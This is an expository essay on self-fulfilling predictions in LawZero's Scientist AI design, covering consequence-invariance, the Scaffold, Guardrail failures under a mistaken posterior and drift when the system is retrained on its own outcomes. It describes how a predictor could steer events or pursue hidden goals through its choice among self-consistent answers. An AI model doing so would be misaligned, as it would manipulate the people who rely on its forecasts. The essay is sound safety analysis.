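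Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Two theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* do not settle the matter in the Bayesian's favour. The first is the convergence result that the S and F predictor could not use because neither of its theories was true. Adding M meets that condition, but the theorem also requires that the observations be independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes separately from the same probabilities, and that no two theories give the data the same probabilities.

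The bank predictor can violate both. If it warns about every bank, M and F assign the data the same probabilities. If its published forecasts change as it learns, and people respond to them, the chance of failure changes too, so the outcomes are not identically distributed.

The second theorem drops these two conditions. It lets each observation depend on everything that came before, including the predictor's past answers. If the true theory starts with weight w, then for any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that its weight never falls below δw is at least 1 − δ. For example, if M starts at 1/1,025 and δ is 5%, the probability that M's weight never falls below 1/20,500 is at least 95%.

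The proof follows the reciprocal of the true theory's weight. Suppose M and F each have weight 1/2, so the reciprocal of M's weight is 2, and the predictor stays silent about the next bank. There are two possible results:

- The bank survives, with probability 95%. M's weight rises to 0.95/1.35, and its reciprocal falls to about 1.42.
- The bank fails, with probability 5%. M's weight falls to 0.05/0.65, and its reciprocal rises to 13.

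The average of the new reciprocals is 0.95 × 1.42 + 0.05 × 13, which is 2 again. The average stays the same because each new reciprocal has the true probability of its outcome in the denominator, and averaging multiplies by that same probability, so the two cancel. With any number of theories, the reciprocal never rises on average.

If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. Setting k to 1/δ gives the theorem. The paper compares the reciprocal to a share price. If a share had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, an investor could buy it, wait for that price and expect a profit, which is impossible if the price never rises on average.

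The theorem puts a lower bound on the true theory's weight but does not guarantee that the weight will grow. It allows M to stay at 1/1,025 forever, while F keeps nearly all the weight and the predictor keeps giving the wrong answer about silent banks. An example in the paper's appendix shows that the bound cannot be much higher. Suppose the true theory gives heads a 5% chance on the first toss of a coin, its rival gives heads a 100% chance, and under both, every later toss is fair. If the first toss is heads and the true theory started with little weight, it loses nearly 95% of that weight, and no later toss can restore it.

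If the true theory starts with no weight, the floor is zero. In another example in the appendix, a predictor watches tosses of a fair coin but has only two theories. One gives heads a fixed chance above one half, and the other gives tails that same chance. If that chance is 80%, each toss multiplies or divides the odds between the theories by 4, so the logarithm of the odds moves up and down at random. The predictor will become nearly certain of one theory, then of the other, and will keep switching forever. It fails to converge because it gives no prior weight to the coin being fair. The paper's main text cites this example to show that the first theorem needs independent, identically distributed data, but the tosses meet that condition.

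An online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that this requirement undermines the theorems' value for safety. To know that the guarantee applies, a designer would need to know that the predictor's theories include a correct model of the world, and establishing that is much of the original safety problem. The objection is fair. A designer can easily check that some of the theories let published answers affect outcomes, but it is much harder to check that one of them correctly describes how depositors, regulators and journalists will react.

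The floor was designed for a different purpose, to make a predictor cautious. The proposed guardrail checks every theory with enough weight and rejects an action if any of them gives it too high a chance of harm. Suppose the action is publishing a warning, which raises the chance of failure by 55 percentage points under M and makes no difference under F. With M at 1/1,025, the weighted average increase is about 0.05 points, too small for anyone to notice. A guardrail that checked M separately would detect the danger even if M's weight never rose.

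It would also have to consult every other theory with that much weight, however far-fetched. Such guardrails were tested on a simulated agent that chose among ten options, where a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended the game. When very improbable theories were included, the guardrail rejected almost every action.

The paper also describes two theories that even silent cases cannot separate in favour of the true one. In one, a variable records whether harm occurred, and in the other it records whether someone reported harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the reports are accurate, so their relative odds don't change. If a report is wrong, the data favour the theory about reports, because the data consist of reports. In the banking case, if an examiner's entries depend on the warnings she has read, the predictor would move towards a theory of what examiners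 write. That theory would predict her entries well, but its answers would be wrong if people took them to be about the banks. Correcting them would require a separate source of information, such as the health survey in the Oakland drug study.

### Beliefs about what nobody tries

When the predictor warns about every bank and believes F, it is in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, studied players in a game who each do what is best given their beliefs. In such an equilibrium, the players' beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game as they actually play it. Their beliefs may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes, but they never see evidence of the mistake because nobody makes that move. Likewise, the predictor is right about what happens to banks when it warns about them, but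 wrong about what would happen if it didn't.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give an example in which exceptions do occur but mislead people. Two countries each grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Now and then, one country elects a socialist government that refuses, and the investor puts all its money into the other country. Economists comparing the two conclude that a country without monopolies produces no benefit, while a country with them produces a total benefit of at least 3 for itself and the investor. They recommend monopolies everywhere. Yet if both refused at once, the investor would still invest, and the benefit per country would be 4.

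Predictions about some cases could also affect the cases the predictor stays silent about. If a predictor stays silent about one bank and warns about all the others, frightened depositors may move their money to the silent bank and make it unusually safe. Or the panic may spread and close it too. Either way, the bank's fate doesn't show what would happen if the predictor published nothing about any bank. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues exclude such spillovers from their model, and so does theory M. To measure them, the predictor would have to stay silent about a whole region or for a whole period.

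Fudenberg and Levine contrast this trap with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical pattern may break down when a government bases a new policy on it. If a false belief leads a government to adopt a bad policy, the policy's visible failure tends to correct the belief. But a false belief that keeps a government from trying a good policy can last indefinitely, because the untried policy produces no evidence against it.

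A predictor might avoid the trap by modelling itself as well as its audience. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. If the agents' theories include the true one, their predictions converge to the true probabilities. This condition is hard to meet, because the true theory has to describe a world that contains the agent, including the way it weighs all its theories. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Even then, they prove only that the agents settle into approximate equilibria in which each acts well by its own beliefs, which can be right about everything the agent observes and still be false about an action it never takes.

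### Theories that are only roughly right

Real predictors will rarely have a theory as exact as M. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* extends the idea of self-confirming beliefs to learners whose theories are all wrong. In such an equilibrium, each learner takes the best actions given her beliefs, and believes only those of her theories that best fit the data her own actions produce. The measure of fit is relative entropy, the average amount by which the log score of the true probabilities exceeds that of the theory's probabilities. It weights each action by how often the learner takes it, so errors about actions she never takes do not count against a theory. The paper proves that if the learners' behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

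This weighting can favour a false theory over one that is nearly true. For example, M could be replaced by a rougher version that puts the chance of failure at 50% after a warning and 10% without one, when the true rates are 60% and 5%. F is exactly right about warned banks but badly wrong about unwarned ones. On average, F gains about 0.03 bits on rough M for every warned bank and loses about 0.98 bits for every unwarned one. If the predictor gives no warning in less than about 3% of cases, F therefore ends up with nearly all the weight in the long run, even though it assumes warnings have no effect and rough M gets their effect nearly right. Above that threshold, rough M does.

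A predictor could consider many versions of M with different rates, and one of them would be close enough to the truth to beat F with fewer silent cases. Warned banks never lower the probability of the exact M relative to F, so any steady supply of silent cases is eventually enough for M to beat F.

The Berk-Nash paper also describes the opposite mistake, in which a learner believes in an influence that does not exist. An instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second one. The two performances are independent, and her comments have no effect. If she criticises everyone below average and praises everyone above it, the criticised students still improve by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the praised students decline by as much. In all her theories, these changes are due to her comments, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise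 does harm, and she starts to criticise even some good performances. If she had a theory that allowed for chance in the first performance, she would learn that her influence is zero.

A predictor could make the same mistake if it warns about banks that have just had an unusually bad quarter. Many of those banks would recover anyway, and the predictor would count their recovery as evidence for a theory in which warnings prompt rescues.

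Adding the true theory later may not displace an established false one. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a learner who uses one model at a time and switches only if a rival makes the data sufficiently more probable. Ba proved that a false model can survive against every possible rival, including the true one, exactly when it supports a self-confirming equilibrium that the learner has some chance of settling into. F supports such an equilibrium for a predictor that always warns, because no rival can better predict the fates of warned banks.

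Ba also showed that the false model needs an entrenched prior to be this secure. A version of F that did not specify the failure rate, and initially treated all rates as equally likely, would give the record of the ten warned banks a probability about 2.8 times lower than M does. M's advantage comes from specifying the 60% rate in advance, not from the silent banks, and a version of F that also specified that rate would give the record the same probability as M does.

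In one of Ba's applications, investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it and never find out that they are wrong, whereas extreme optimists trade and gradually learn the truth. Fudenberg and Levine explain that people can correct such false beliefs by experimenting, and that patient people experiment more because they expect to use what they learn. A predictor that isn't rewarded for outcomes has no such reason to experiment, so its operators would have to do it by choosing which answers to withhold. Whether Scientist AI's operators would do this matters most when they retrain it on what followed its answers.

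## Scientist AI within one training run

Between training runs, Scientist AI learns nothing from what happens after it answers. The feedback in the earlier examples therefore can't start, because it depended on each outcome changing the weights behind the next answer. But people still read and act on what the system publishes, and several different answers might each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues divide the work between the predictor, which estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold, an ordinary program around the predictor that decides what to publish.

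### What the predictor learns from

The predictor works with statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and treats each one as a variable. A preparatory step rewrites raw text as statements of this kind, so "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes "Yoshua uttered Hello!". Direct measurements, computed results and proved statements enter the data as facts. Almost everything else enters as a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date. For example, the data would include the true statement that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, even though the claim itself is false.

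This affects the bank examiner whose judgement depends on the warnings she has read. The data would record that she called a bank insolvent on a certain date, but not whether it was. Training must consider the bank's actual insolvency as a possible explanation of her entry, and can also consider others, such as the warning. Treating her entry and the bank's insolvency as separate variables doesn't guarantee a correct answer about the bank, since the predictor observes only the entry. Bengio and colleagues assume, with informal arguments but no proof, that factual explanations will usually prevail because one fact can explain what many different people wrote.

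A theory in this design is a causal model, a program that calculates each variable from its causes and some random noise. One causal model might list a published warning among the causes of a bank's failure, as theory M does, while another lists only the bank's accounts. Every model starts with some weight, and shorter ones generally start with more. If P₀ is the prior and D the dataset, the posterior probability of y, given the background facts x in a question, is

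P(y | x, D) = P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D)

Developers train a neural network to approximate this number for any question. Bengio and colleagues require at least one of the causal models to be correct, and argue that a language with mathematics and computer code can express that model. In principle, the set of theories is then not misspecified, but a finite network can't weigh every possible program.

### Why one run contains no loop

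In the bank example, theory F gained weight because the failures that followed the warnings entered the data. In Scientist AI, the dataset is complete before the run produces any answers. So if the predictor gives the first bank a 5.1% chance of failure, it gives the eleventh the same 5.1%, even if six of the first ten have closed. In the bank example, updating on those failures raised the chance to 59%.

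The Scientist AI design admits only causal models in which a run's answers do not cause, directly or indirectly, anything in that run's dataset, so no theory can explain the data as an effect of answers that did not yet exist. The restriction doesn't cover answers from earlier runs, which may have influenced a later dataset.

Training must also never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired effects of its answers. This rule forbids some engineering that looks harmless, such as deploying ten saved versions of the network for a week each and keeping the one with the fewest errors. That would favour a version whose forecasts come true because people believe them, so the developer must choose between versions using the fixed dataset alone. Current AI assistants, by contrast, learn to "care" about the consequences of what they write because developers train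 them to please users, according to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*.

The predictor still has to learn what effects its answers would have, so training can include simulated chains of events that begin with a published answer. The learning signal stops at that answer, so training adjusts the network to predict the consequences more accurately, but never to give a different answer because its consequences would be easier to predict.

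Finally, training has only one correct result. The formula above gives a single number whenever its denominator is above zero, and the training objective is at its minimum only when the network gives that number for every question. If several results were equally good, an accident of training or a hidden preference could determine which one the network learned. Questions about the effects of an answer also have one correct result, because each question specifies which answer q to assume was published. The predictor in effect estimates the response function r(q), which has one value for each q even if it has three fixed points.

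The predictor keeps no memory between questions, but past outcomes can still affect its answers if a question includes them. If a user asks about the next bank and mentions that six of the last ten banks failed, the predictor, with only S and F to choose from, would again answer 59%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next question could turn it into an agent, and advises against this when the system is meant to be non-agentic. A question that does include past outcomes should also state what the system had published in each case, since a theory like M needs that information.

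A fixed dataset may also record the outcomes of other forecasters' self-confirming predictions, such as bank runs that followed a newspaper's warning or deaths that followed a doctor's decision to withdraw life support. A predictor could learn false theories from those records in a single training run, but its own answers would not add evidence for those theories.

### Consequence-invariance

The ban on using consequences as a training signal governs how developers write the training code. Bengio and colleagues also define a mathematical property, consequence-invariance, that captures the same idea using shuffles of the possible worlds. A shuffle is a reversible rearrangement that leaves the past unchanged and gives every event a counterpart with the same prior probability. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it always gives the same answer when every event in a question is replaced by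 its counterpart.

Suppose a bank's accounts are weak with prior probability 60% and strong with probability 40%, and someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow. There are four possible worlds:

| Accounts (past) | Coin (future) | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Heads | 30% |
| Weak | Tails | 30% |
| Strong | Heads | 20% |
| Strong | Tails | 20% |

Exchanging heads and tails is a valid shuffle. If the data show that the accounts are weak, heads and tails each have a posterior probability of 0.30/0.60. A consequence-invariant predictor has to give them the same probability, whatever might depend on the toss. But if the bank has a 5% probability of failing, exchanging "the bank fails" with "the bank survives" is not a valid shuffle, so consequence invariance does not restrict the probability the predictor gives to failure.

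The same reasoning proves that the Bayesian posterior is always consequence-invariant. The posterior is a ratio of two prior probabilities. A shuffle doesn't alter the data, which lie in the past, or the prior probability of any event, so the ratio stays the same.

A half-trained network will make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues do not require every predictor produced during training to have this property. They require the training process to treat any predictor and its shuffled version alike. A process that favoured predictors because publishing their answers made heads more likely would fail this requirement, since swapping heads and tails would reverse which predictors it favoured. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is strong and hard to test from a system's behaviour, and they have not yet worked out exactly how it relates to the informal ban.

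The main example is a random walk in which a marker moves one place left or right along a line at each step. The chance of a move to the right equals the probability the predictor publishes, except that it never goes below 25% or above 75%. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so the predictor could steer the marker by choosing which one to publish. For example, it could keep the marker near position 10 by publishing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

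Consequence-invariance rules this out through a shuffle that exchanges left and right. If the predictor publishes a 75% chance of a rightward move at position 5, it must publish a 75% chance of a leftward move at position −5. At position 0, it must publish 50% for each direction. The rule that steers towards 10 publishes a 75% chance of a rightward move at both 5 and −5, so it isn't consequence-invariant.

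Bengio and colleagues name two gaps in the protection. Position 0 is its own mirror image, so a predictor may still steer the marker towards it from both sides. The strength of the protection also depends on how many suitable shuffles exist and whether the predictor's language can express them, neither of which they analyse. A third gap follows from the mirror rule. A predictor may pull the marker towards 10 whenever it is right of 0 and towards −10 whenever it is left of 0. Starting from 0, the marker would end up near one or the other by chance, much as the A/B predictor could settle on either of two theories.

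The result also depends on the prior over published answers. In the example, this prior treats all possible answers alike. If the prior had instead given probability 1 to one self-consistent set of forecasts, that set would have been consequence-invariant, even if its forecasts steered towards 10. Consequence-invariance can therefore keep training from favouring a self-fulfilling answer for its effects, but it can't always determine which self-fulfilling answer is the right one to publish.

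Since the trained network only approximates the posterior, Bengio and colleagues need a further argument that its errors won't be dangerous. They consider harms that would require the predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few networks with the same training loss make such a pattern of errors, and that no training signal would lead to those networks. Their theorem bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of loss before training, and the second is the largest factor by which training could increase this share. They say neither number can be computed directly in practice. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power, and a self-confirming theory can be such a mistake.

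### Questions that assume the answer has no influence

*Superintelligent Agents* noted in 2025 that even a purely predictive system might in effect be free to choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies. One remedy it proposed was to ask how likely an event would be if the answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted the answer immediately. In the bank example, the correct answer is then the silent rate of 5%, regardless of how depositors would react to reading it.

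Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the assumption becomes false as soon as someone reads the answer. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer no longer describes the actual world. For the bank whose regulator responds to warnings, the system would answer 80%, the failure rate without a warning. Once the regulator read this, the true chance would fall to 32%.

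The objection is right about forecasts of what will happen. But a regulator deciding whether to step in needs the 80% figure, just as a doctor considering whether to withdraw life support needs the patient's prognosis with continued treatment. The answer misleads the regulator only if she takes it as a forecast of what will happen after she reads it.

Another version of the question assumes that the system does not exist at all, which removes much more than its answer. Its chips, electricity and staff would be put to other uses, with small effects on the economy and perhaps even on the weather. Every prediction would be about a world slightly different from the real one.

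A technical difficulty also arises if the assumption contradicts the training data, because the denominator in the formula for the posterior is then zero. The correct answer is undefined, and training can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and suggests that a second copy of the system check whether showing people the first copy's answer might do harm. That check could stop some harmful answers, but it would not make the first copy's answer correct.

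Heitzig reports that Fornasiere and colleagues also propose questions of this kind in their 2026 overview, so LawZero's researchers haven't abandoned them.

### Predicting the effect of each possible answer

In *Safety from Honesty*, the predictor instead estimates the probability of an event under do(published answer = q), for any q that the Scaffold might publish. Because do() sets the answer from outside, the predictor does not treat q as evidence about the past. One permitted value of q is "no prediction", so the predictor can still estimate the silent rate.

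The Scaffold then looks for an answer that satisfies

q = predictor's estimate of the event, given do(published answer = q)

This is a fixed point of the response function as the predictor estimates it. If there are several, the Scaffold has to choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the system's accuracy on the fixed dataset or the lowest predicted risk of harm. For the response function with fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, a Scaffold that treats bank failure as the harm would publish 0.1.

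The Scaffold would then choose an answer for its effects, which the predictor is trained not to do. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the choice happens in readable code rather than in the network's weights. That is an advantage, but someone who sees only the published 10% would not learn that publishing 90% would have been just as accurate. The fixed-point condition also allows the unstable answer, 0.8, so the criteria would have to exclude it.

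If there is no fixed point, the Scaffold can publish the answer that comes closest to being one, though even that may not be very close. In the earlier example where an event always happens after a forecast of one half or less and never after a higher one, the best answer is one half, which is wrong by 50 percentage points.

Before publishing an answer, the Scaffold also compares the odds of harm with and without it, and withholds the answer if publishing it would raise those odds too much. This comparison uses the predictor's average over all theories, so it would miss the danger of a warning while theory M has little weight. The guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* avoids this problem by checking theories separately.

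The approach therefore depends on how well the predictor knows the response function before it has published anything in the current run. Bengio and colleagues require that the mechanisms governing future events also governed some past ones. A predictor might learn how depositors react to forecasts from their past reactions to newspapers and credit-rating agencies, but depositors might react differently to an AI system they trust more. Bengio and colleagues also suggest creating small situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. If those situations included silent cases, they would provide the evidence that the always-warning predictor lacked.

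### A set of answers fixed by rule

Heitzig accepts that a predictor's answers influence events, since people consult it in order to act on them. He worries that a capable system with any choice among self-consistent answers could use that choice to pursue hidden goals. He proposes reporting a set of probabilities determined by a rule, so that the system has nothing to choose.

In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 10% would discourage people enough to make 10% correct, and announcing 90% would bring in enough extra money and effort to make 90% correct. Announcing 80% would also make 80% correct, but that fixed point is unstable.

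Requiring the set to contain the true chance of success after it has been announced does not determine which set to announce. The set containing only 10% meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 90%. These two sets share no member, so there is no single smallest valid set, and the system would again have to choose. The full range from 0% to 100% also qualifies, but it gives the founder no information.

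Heitzig's stronger condition covers readers who narrow an answer down. Someone who hears "10% to 40%" might settle on 30% and act on that belief. Heitzig therefore requires the set to contain exactly those probabilities that could result from readers adopting some part of it. Adopting no part also counts, so the set always includes the chance of success when the system gives no answer. A larger set allows all the readings of a smaller one and perhaps more, so enlarging a set never removes a possible result. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a smallest valid set therefore exists, and the system reports that set.

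To find it, the system starts with no answer and keeps adding the results of every possible reading. Heitzig gives the start-up a 40% chance of success without an answer, and assumes that a vague answer unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 40%. His formula gives these first results:

| What readers believe | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|
| No answer | 40% |
| 40% | 31% |
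| 31% | 23% |
| Either 31% or 40% | 27% |

The next step considers every combination of these four numbers, and so on. The final set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It includes neither 80% nor 90%, because the process starts at 40%, below the unstable point at 80%, and moves down from there.

Heitzig acknowledges that this answer has gaps and leaves out the optimistic outcome entirely. He offers a variant that must include every self-consistent number, which gives the range from 10% to 90%. This range treats all the outcomes evenly but tells the founder very little. If the system announced it, the true chance would be about 41%. His method removes the system's choice, but the designers still have to decide whether to report the smallest set or the even-handed one.

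A simpler version reports only intervals. Suppose a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, and announcing a range never leads to an outcome beyond those that its individual members would produce. The interval then runs from the chance of success without any answer to the fixed point reached by repeatedly asking for an updated forecast. The start-up example violates the second condition, but an audience that met both conditions and reacted to single numbers as the start-up's audience does would receive the answer "10% to 40%". This is more informative than either number alone. If the answer has no influence, the interval shrinks to a single number.

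The calculation can become unmanageable within a few steps, because a set of four numbers has 16 subsets and a set of 16 has 65,536. Heitzig shows that rounding to a fixed grid guarantees that the search ends, and that intervals need much less computation under the two conditions above. Readers also have to act on a range, whereas the Scaffold in *Safety from Honesty* publishes one output. However, a range could be useful for a guardrail, which could publish the answer, withhold it or refer the case to someone else based on the highest estimate of harm.

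Heitzig leaves the hardest problem open. His method needs an estimate of what would happen after every possible report, but the system can learn only from the outcome of the report it makes. If the leading theory wrongly leaves out the report's influence, the estimates will be the same for every report and the set will contain a single number. A predictor relying on theory F would report exactly 60% for a sound bank, with no sign that the risk would have been 5% if it had published nothing.

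## Scientist AI retrained on what followed its answers

Scientist AI cannot learn from the effects of its own answers within a single training run, because its dataset is complete before it gives any, but a later run can learn from them. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed consequences of published answers to the data, though "only as ordinary contextualized observations in a future enlarged dataset" and not as a reward. These observations will still affect the next posterior like any other evidence, and ordinary evidence was enough for theory F to gain weight in the bank example.

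The paper's introduction seems to rule out such retraining, because it describes training without a feedback loop in which "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors". The retraining is compatible with that description if "selection" means choosing one predictor over another because of its effects. A bank's closure could then change what the next predictor believes about banks, as long as nobody chooses a predictor because it caused the closure.

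### From a published answer to the next posterior

Suppose people ask the first run about a new kind of online bank that it has almost no data on. The Scaffold publishes a 5.1% chance of failure for one of these banks. That is high for a bank, and depositors take it as a warning. The bank is sound, but they withdraw their money and it closes a week later. The second run's dataset will almost certainly contain the regulator's notice of the closure, but it will contain the published estimate only if someone kept a record of it.

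The design can represent such a record because every published answer is a variable in the causal models, named after the question and the run that answered it. The second run can therefore treat the first run's warning as a cause of the closure, which makes theory M available to it.

A log of the warning would record what the system published, but it would add no evidence that the bank was frail, because the forecast came from data that the second run already has. News coverage based on the forecast can look like new evidence. Suppose five newspapers report that the bank is in trouble, and each report would be three times as likely if the bank were frail. A predictor that treats the reports as independent multiplies the odds that the bank was frail by 3^5, or 243. If all five newspapers relied on the published forecast, the correct factor is 1. The argument that facts usually prevail because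 one fact can explain many claims does not help here, since one published forecast can explain all five reports just as simply. The second run therefore needs a record of the forecast.

Suppose the first run warned about ten such banks and six closed. The second run starts from the original prior and updates on the old data and the ten new outcomes together. The odds of F over S rise by a factor of 94,000, as before, and the forecast for the next bank rises from 5.1% to about 59%. The odds of M over S rise by the same factor, so F remains about a thousand times as probable as M.

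Training in separate runs reduces the role of luck. Take a predictor that starts with one imaginary case of each kind and whose audience makes every published probability accurate, as in the Pólya urn. If it updates after every case, the standard deviation of its final answer across histories is 29 percentage points. If it retrains only after every 100 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 6 points, because the first hundred outcomes all follow the same published probability of 50%. But longer runs don't help with F, because F's gains came from the effect of the warnings, not from chance.

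### Whether the guarantees extend across runs

Each run's posterior is consequence-invariant relative to its own dataset, even if earlier answers helped produce that dataset, because the proof doesn't depend on how the data came about. But the shuffles in the definition must leave the past unchanged, and Bengio and colleagues count every causal model as part of the past. The property therefore doesn't limit how much weight F or M receives, only what the predictor may answer about future events given those weights.

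Bengio and colleagues also describe Bayesian updating as "consequence-blind": theories gain or lose weight according to how well they explain the fixed dataset, regardless of what deploying the resulting predictor would cause. This is accurate for a single run, since Bayes' rule uses only the prior and the data.

The description is misleading over several runs, because each update gives full weight to the effects of earlier answers even though it ignores the effects its own answers will have. After ten warnings and six closures, the second run multiplies the odds of F over S by 94,000. If the first run's Scaffold had published no warnings and all ten banks had survived, the second run would have divided those odds by about 5,700. The decision to publish could change the second run's odds by a factor of more than 500 million, although the banks were equally sound in both cases.

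This does not make the sequence of predictors an agent. The closures raised the probability of a theory, but they brought the first predictor no reward and gave later predictors no incentive to cause more. Developers could still introduce a goal-directed pressure if they compared successive designs by their accuracy in use and built each new version from the most accurate one. The ban on choosing between saved versions in this way applies within one run, and the wording in the introduction would extend it to successive designs. Even with that extension, the ban cannot stop customers from buying whichever system has the best-looking record.

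The safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, and it can apply to each run separately. If the bound were 1 in 10,000 for each of twenty runs, the chance that any of them produced a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 500. This assumes that every run starts from a new random network. A developer might save money by starting the second run from the first run's trained network, but would then have to justify the bound again for that starting point.

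A bigger limitation is that the theorem defines a predictor as dangerous if its guarded answers would raise the odds of harm too much according to the current posterior. If the second run's posterior wrongly favours F, a predictor that reproduces it exactly is safe by this definition, even though its warnings close sound banks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards, and they leave open whether the guarantee still holds when several Scientist AI predictors interact. Successive runs do interact, because one run's answers help produce the next run's data.

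LawZero does not appear to have published any experiment on retraining. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's July announcement of the safety case, mentions proposals for testing the case's assumptions. The proposals in the paper include checking whether a predictor distinguishes facts from claims and searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar training loss. Neither test would involve retraining a predictor on what followed its answers.

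### What in the design resists drift

The larger dataset keeps all the old data, which date from before the system published anything, so every bank in the old data is a silent case. Suppose the old data had included twenty banks of the new kind, of which one failed. F's odds relative to both S and M would then have fallen by a factor of more than a million. After the ten warnings, S would still lead, but one more closure after a warning would put M ahead of it, and F would be far behind both. Drift is therefore a danger mainly for questions with little old data, such as those about new kinds of institution or technology.

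A more elaborate false theory, that these banks were sound until about the time the system launched and have been frail since, would fit the old silent cases and the new closures as well as M does. The requirement that future events share causal mechanisms with past ones helps, because the theory must then include a cause for the change, such as a new regulation, and not just a date on which the laws of banking changed. This makes the theory longer.

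Shared mechanisms can also make M shorter. If the old data include runs on other banks after newspaper warnings, the predictor already needs a mechanism for how depositors react to bad news. M then only has to add that they react the same way to the system's forecasts. If that takes three extra bits instead of ten, F's lead over M falls from 1,024:1 to 8:1, and three silent banks that survive are enough to reverse it.

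One of the small experiments that Bengio and colleagues suggest could be a game in which volunteers deposit small sums with imaginary banks and see forecasts for only some of the banks. This would show that forecasts can cause runs, but the size of the effect might differ when people's life savings are at stake. The operators would also have to repeat such experiments as the audience changed.

### What could keep a false theory in place

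All these protections depend on records of what the system published. Suppose the first run warned about ten banks, six of which failed, and gave no warning about ten others, all of which survived. With a log of the warnings, M makes the twenty outcomes about 145 times more probable than does a theory in which every bank has a 30% chance of failing, whatever the system publishes. Without the log, M's predictions depend on the chance that each bank received a warning. If that chance is 50%, for example, M gives every bank a 32.5% chance of failing, and the two theories fit the outcomes almost equally well.

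Even a complete log of answers would not show who read them. A depositor might see a forecast about one bank and take her money out of another. A doctor might ask a question in private and change a patient's treatment without mentioning the answer in the notes.

The results also depend on which outcomes people record. Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of statements for the dataset as external to the causal models, so no theory includes a mechanism for it. This assumption can be badly wrong when the news covers failures but not survivals. Suppose M is true, and 5 of 100 banks fail in silence. A full record favours M over F by a factor of about 10^30. If the dataset contains only the five failures, and the predictor treats the choice of records as uninformative, the evidence favours F by a factor of about 249,000. This resembles the crime database that left out patrols on which officers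 found nothing. Published answers can make the distortion worse by drawing journalists' attention to particular banks. Developers could avoid the distortion by recording whether each bank fails or stays open.

Even if the exact posterior favoured M, approximate inference could leave the network's answers looking like F's. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain a record, and the predictor averages over a small sample of them. When someone makes a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true, but it doesn't have to include the possibility that a published answer led to the claim or the event. If only 1% of its samples mention the warning, a prediction that averages over 20 samples will leave the warning out 82% of the time. A fairly simple fix would be to require the Explainer to consider earlier published answers on the same subject.

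The predictor also won't look for the missing evidence itself, because it has no drive to experiment. Fornasiere and colleagues rightly consider this a safety feature, since a predictor with such a drive might cause bank runs to gather evidence. They also say that getting accurate answers about the effects of hypothetical outputs is an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues do require that, as the dataset grows, it come to contain all the information about the causal model that observable events could provide. They count an event as observable if it has some chance of entering the dataset or if one could deduce it from events that do. If the Scaffold warns about every bank, what happens to an unwarned bank is not observable. M and F then agree about everything observable, so the data can meet the requirement without distinguishing them. If the Scaffold sometimes gives no warning, outcomes without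 a warning must eventually enter the dataset. But Bengio and colleagues set no deadline for this and assign nobody to collect those outcomes, so the operators still have to produce the data that would solve the problem.

### What the Guardrail would do

The choice between F and M may still matter even though the Guardrail is supposed to stop answers that would do harm. Bengio and colleagues don't work through this case, but their rule applies easily to the bank theories. The Guardrail takes the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), if the Scaffold releases an answer and subtracts the log-odds of harm if the Scaffold withholds it. Here the harm is the bank's failure and the answer is a warning.

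| Posterior | Chance of failure if released | Chance of failure if withheld | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M certain | 60% | 5% | 3.35 |
| F certain | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| F ahead of M by 1,024 to 1 | 60% | 59.9% | 0.002 |
| F and M equally probable | 60% | 32.5% | 1.14 |
| M ahead of F by 5.6 to 1 | 60% | 13.4% | 2.27 |

Suppose the designers set the threshold at 0.5. When F has far more weight than M, the Guardrail releases a warning that actually raises the bank's chance of failure from 5% to 60%. This can happen even if the network matches the posterior perfectly. M would need at least about 22% of the weight for the Guardrail to withhold the warning. Starting from odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of F, seven banks that received no warning and all survived would be enough to give M that weight.

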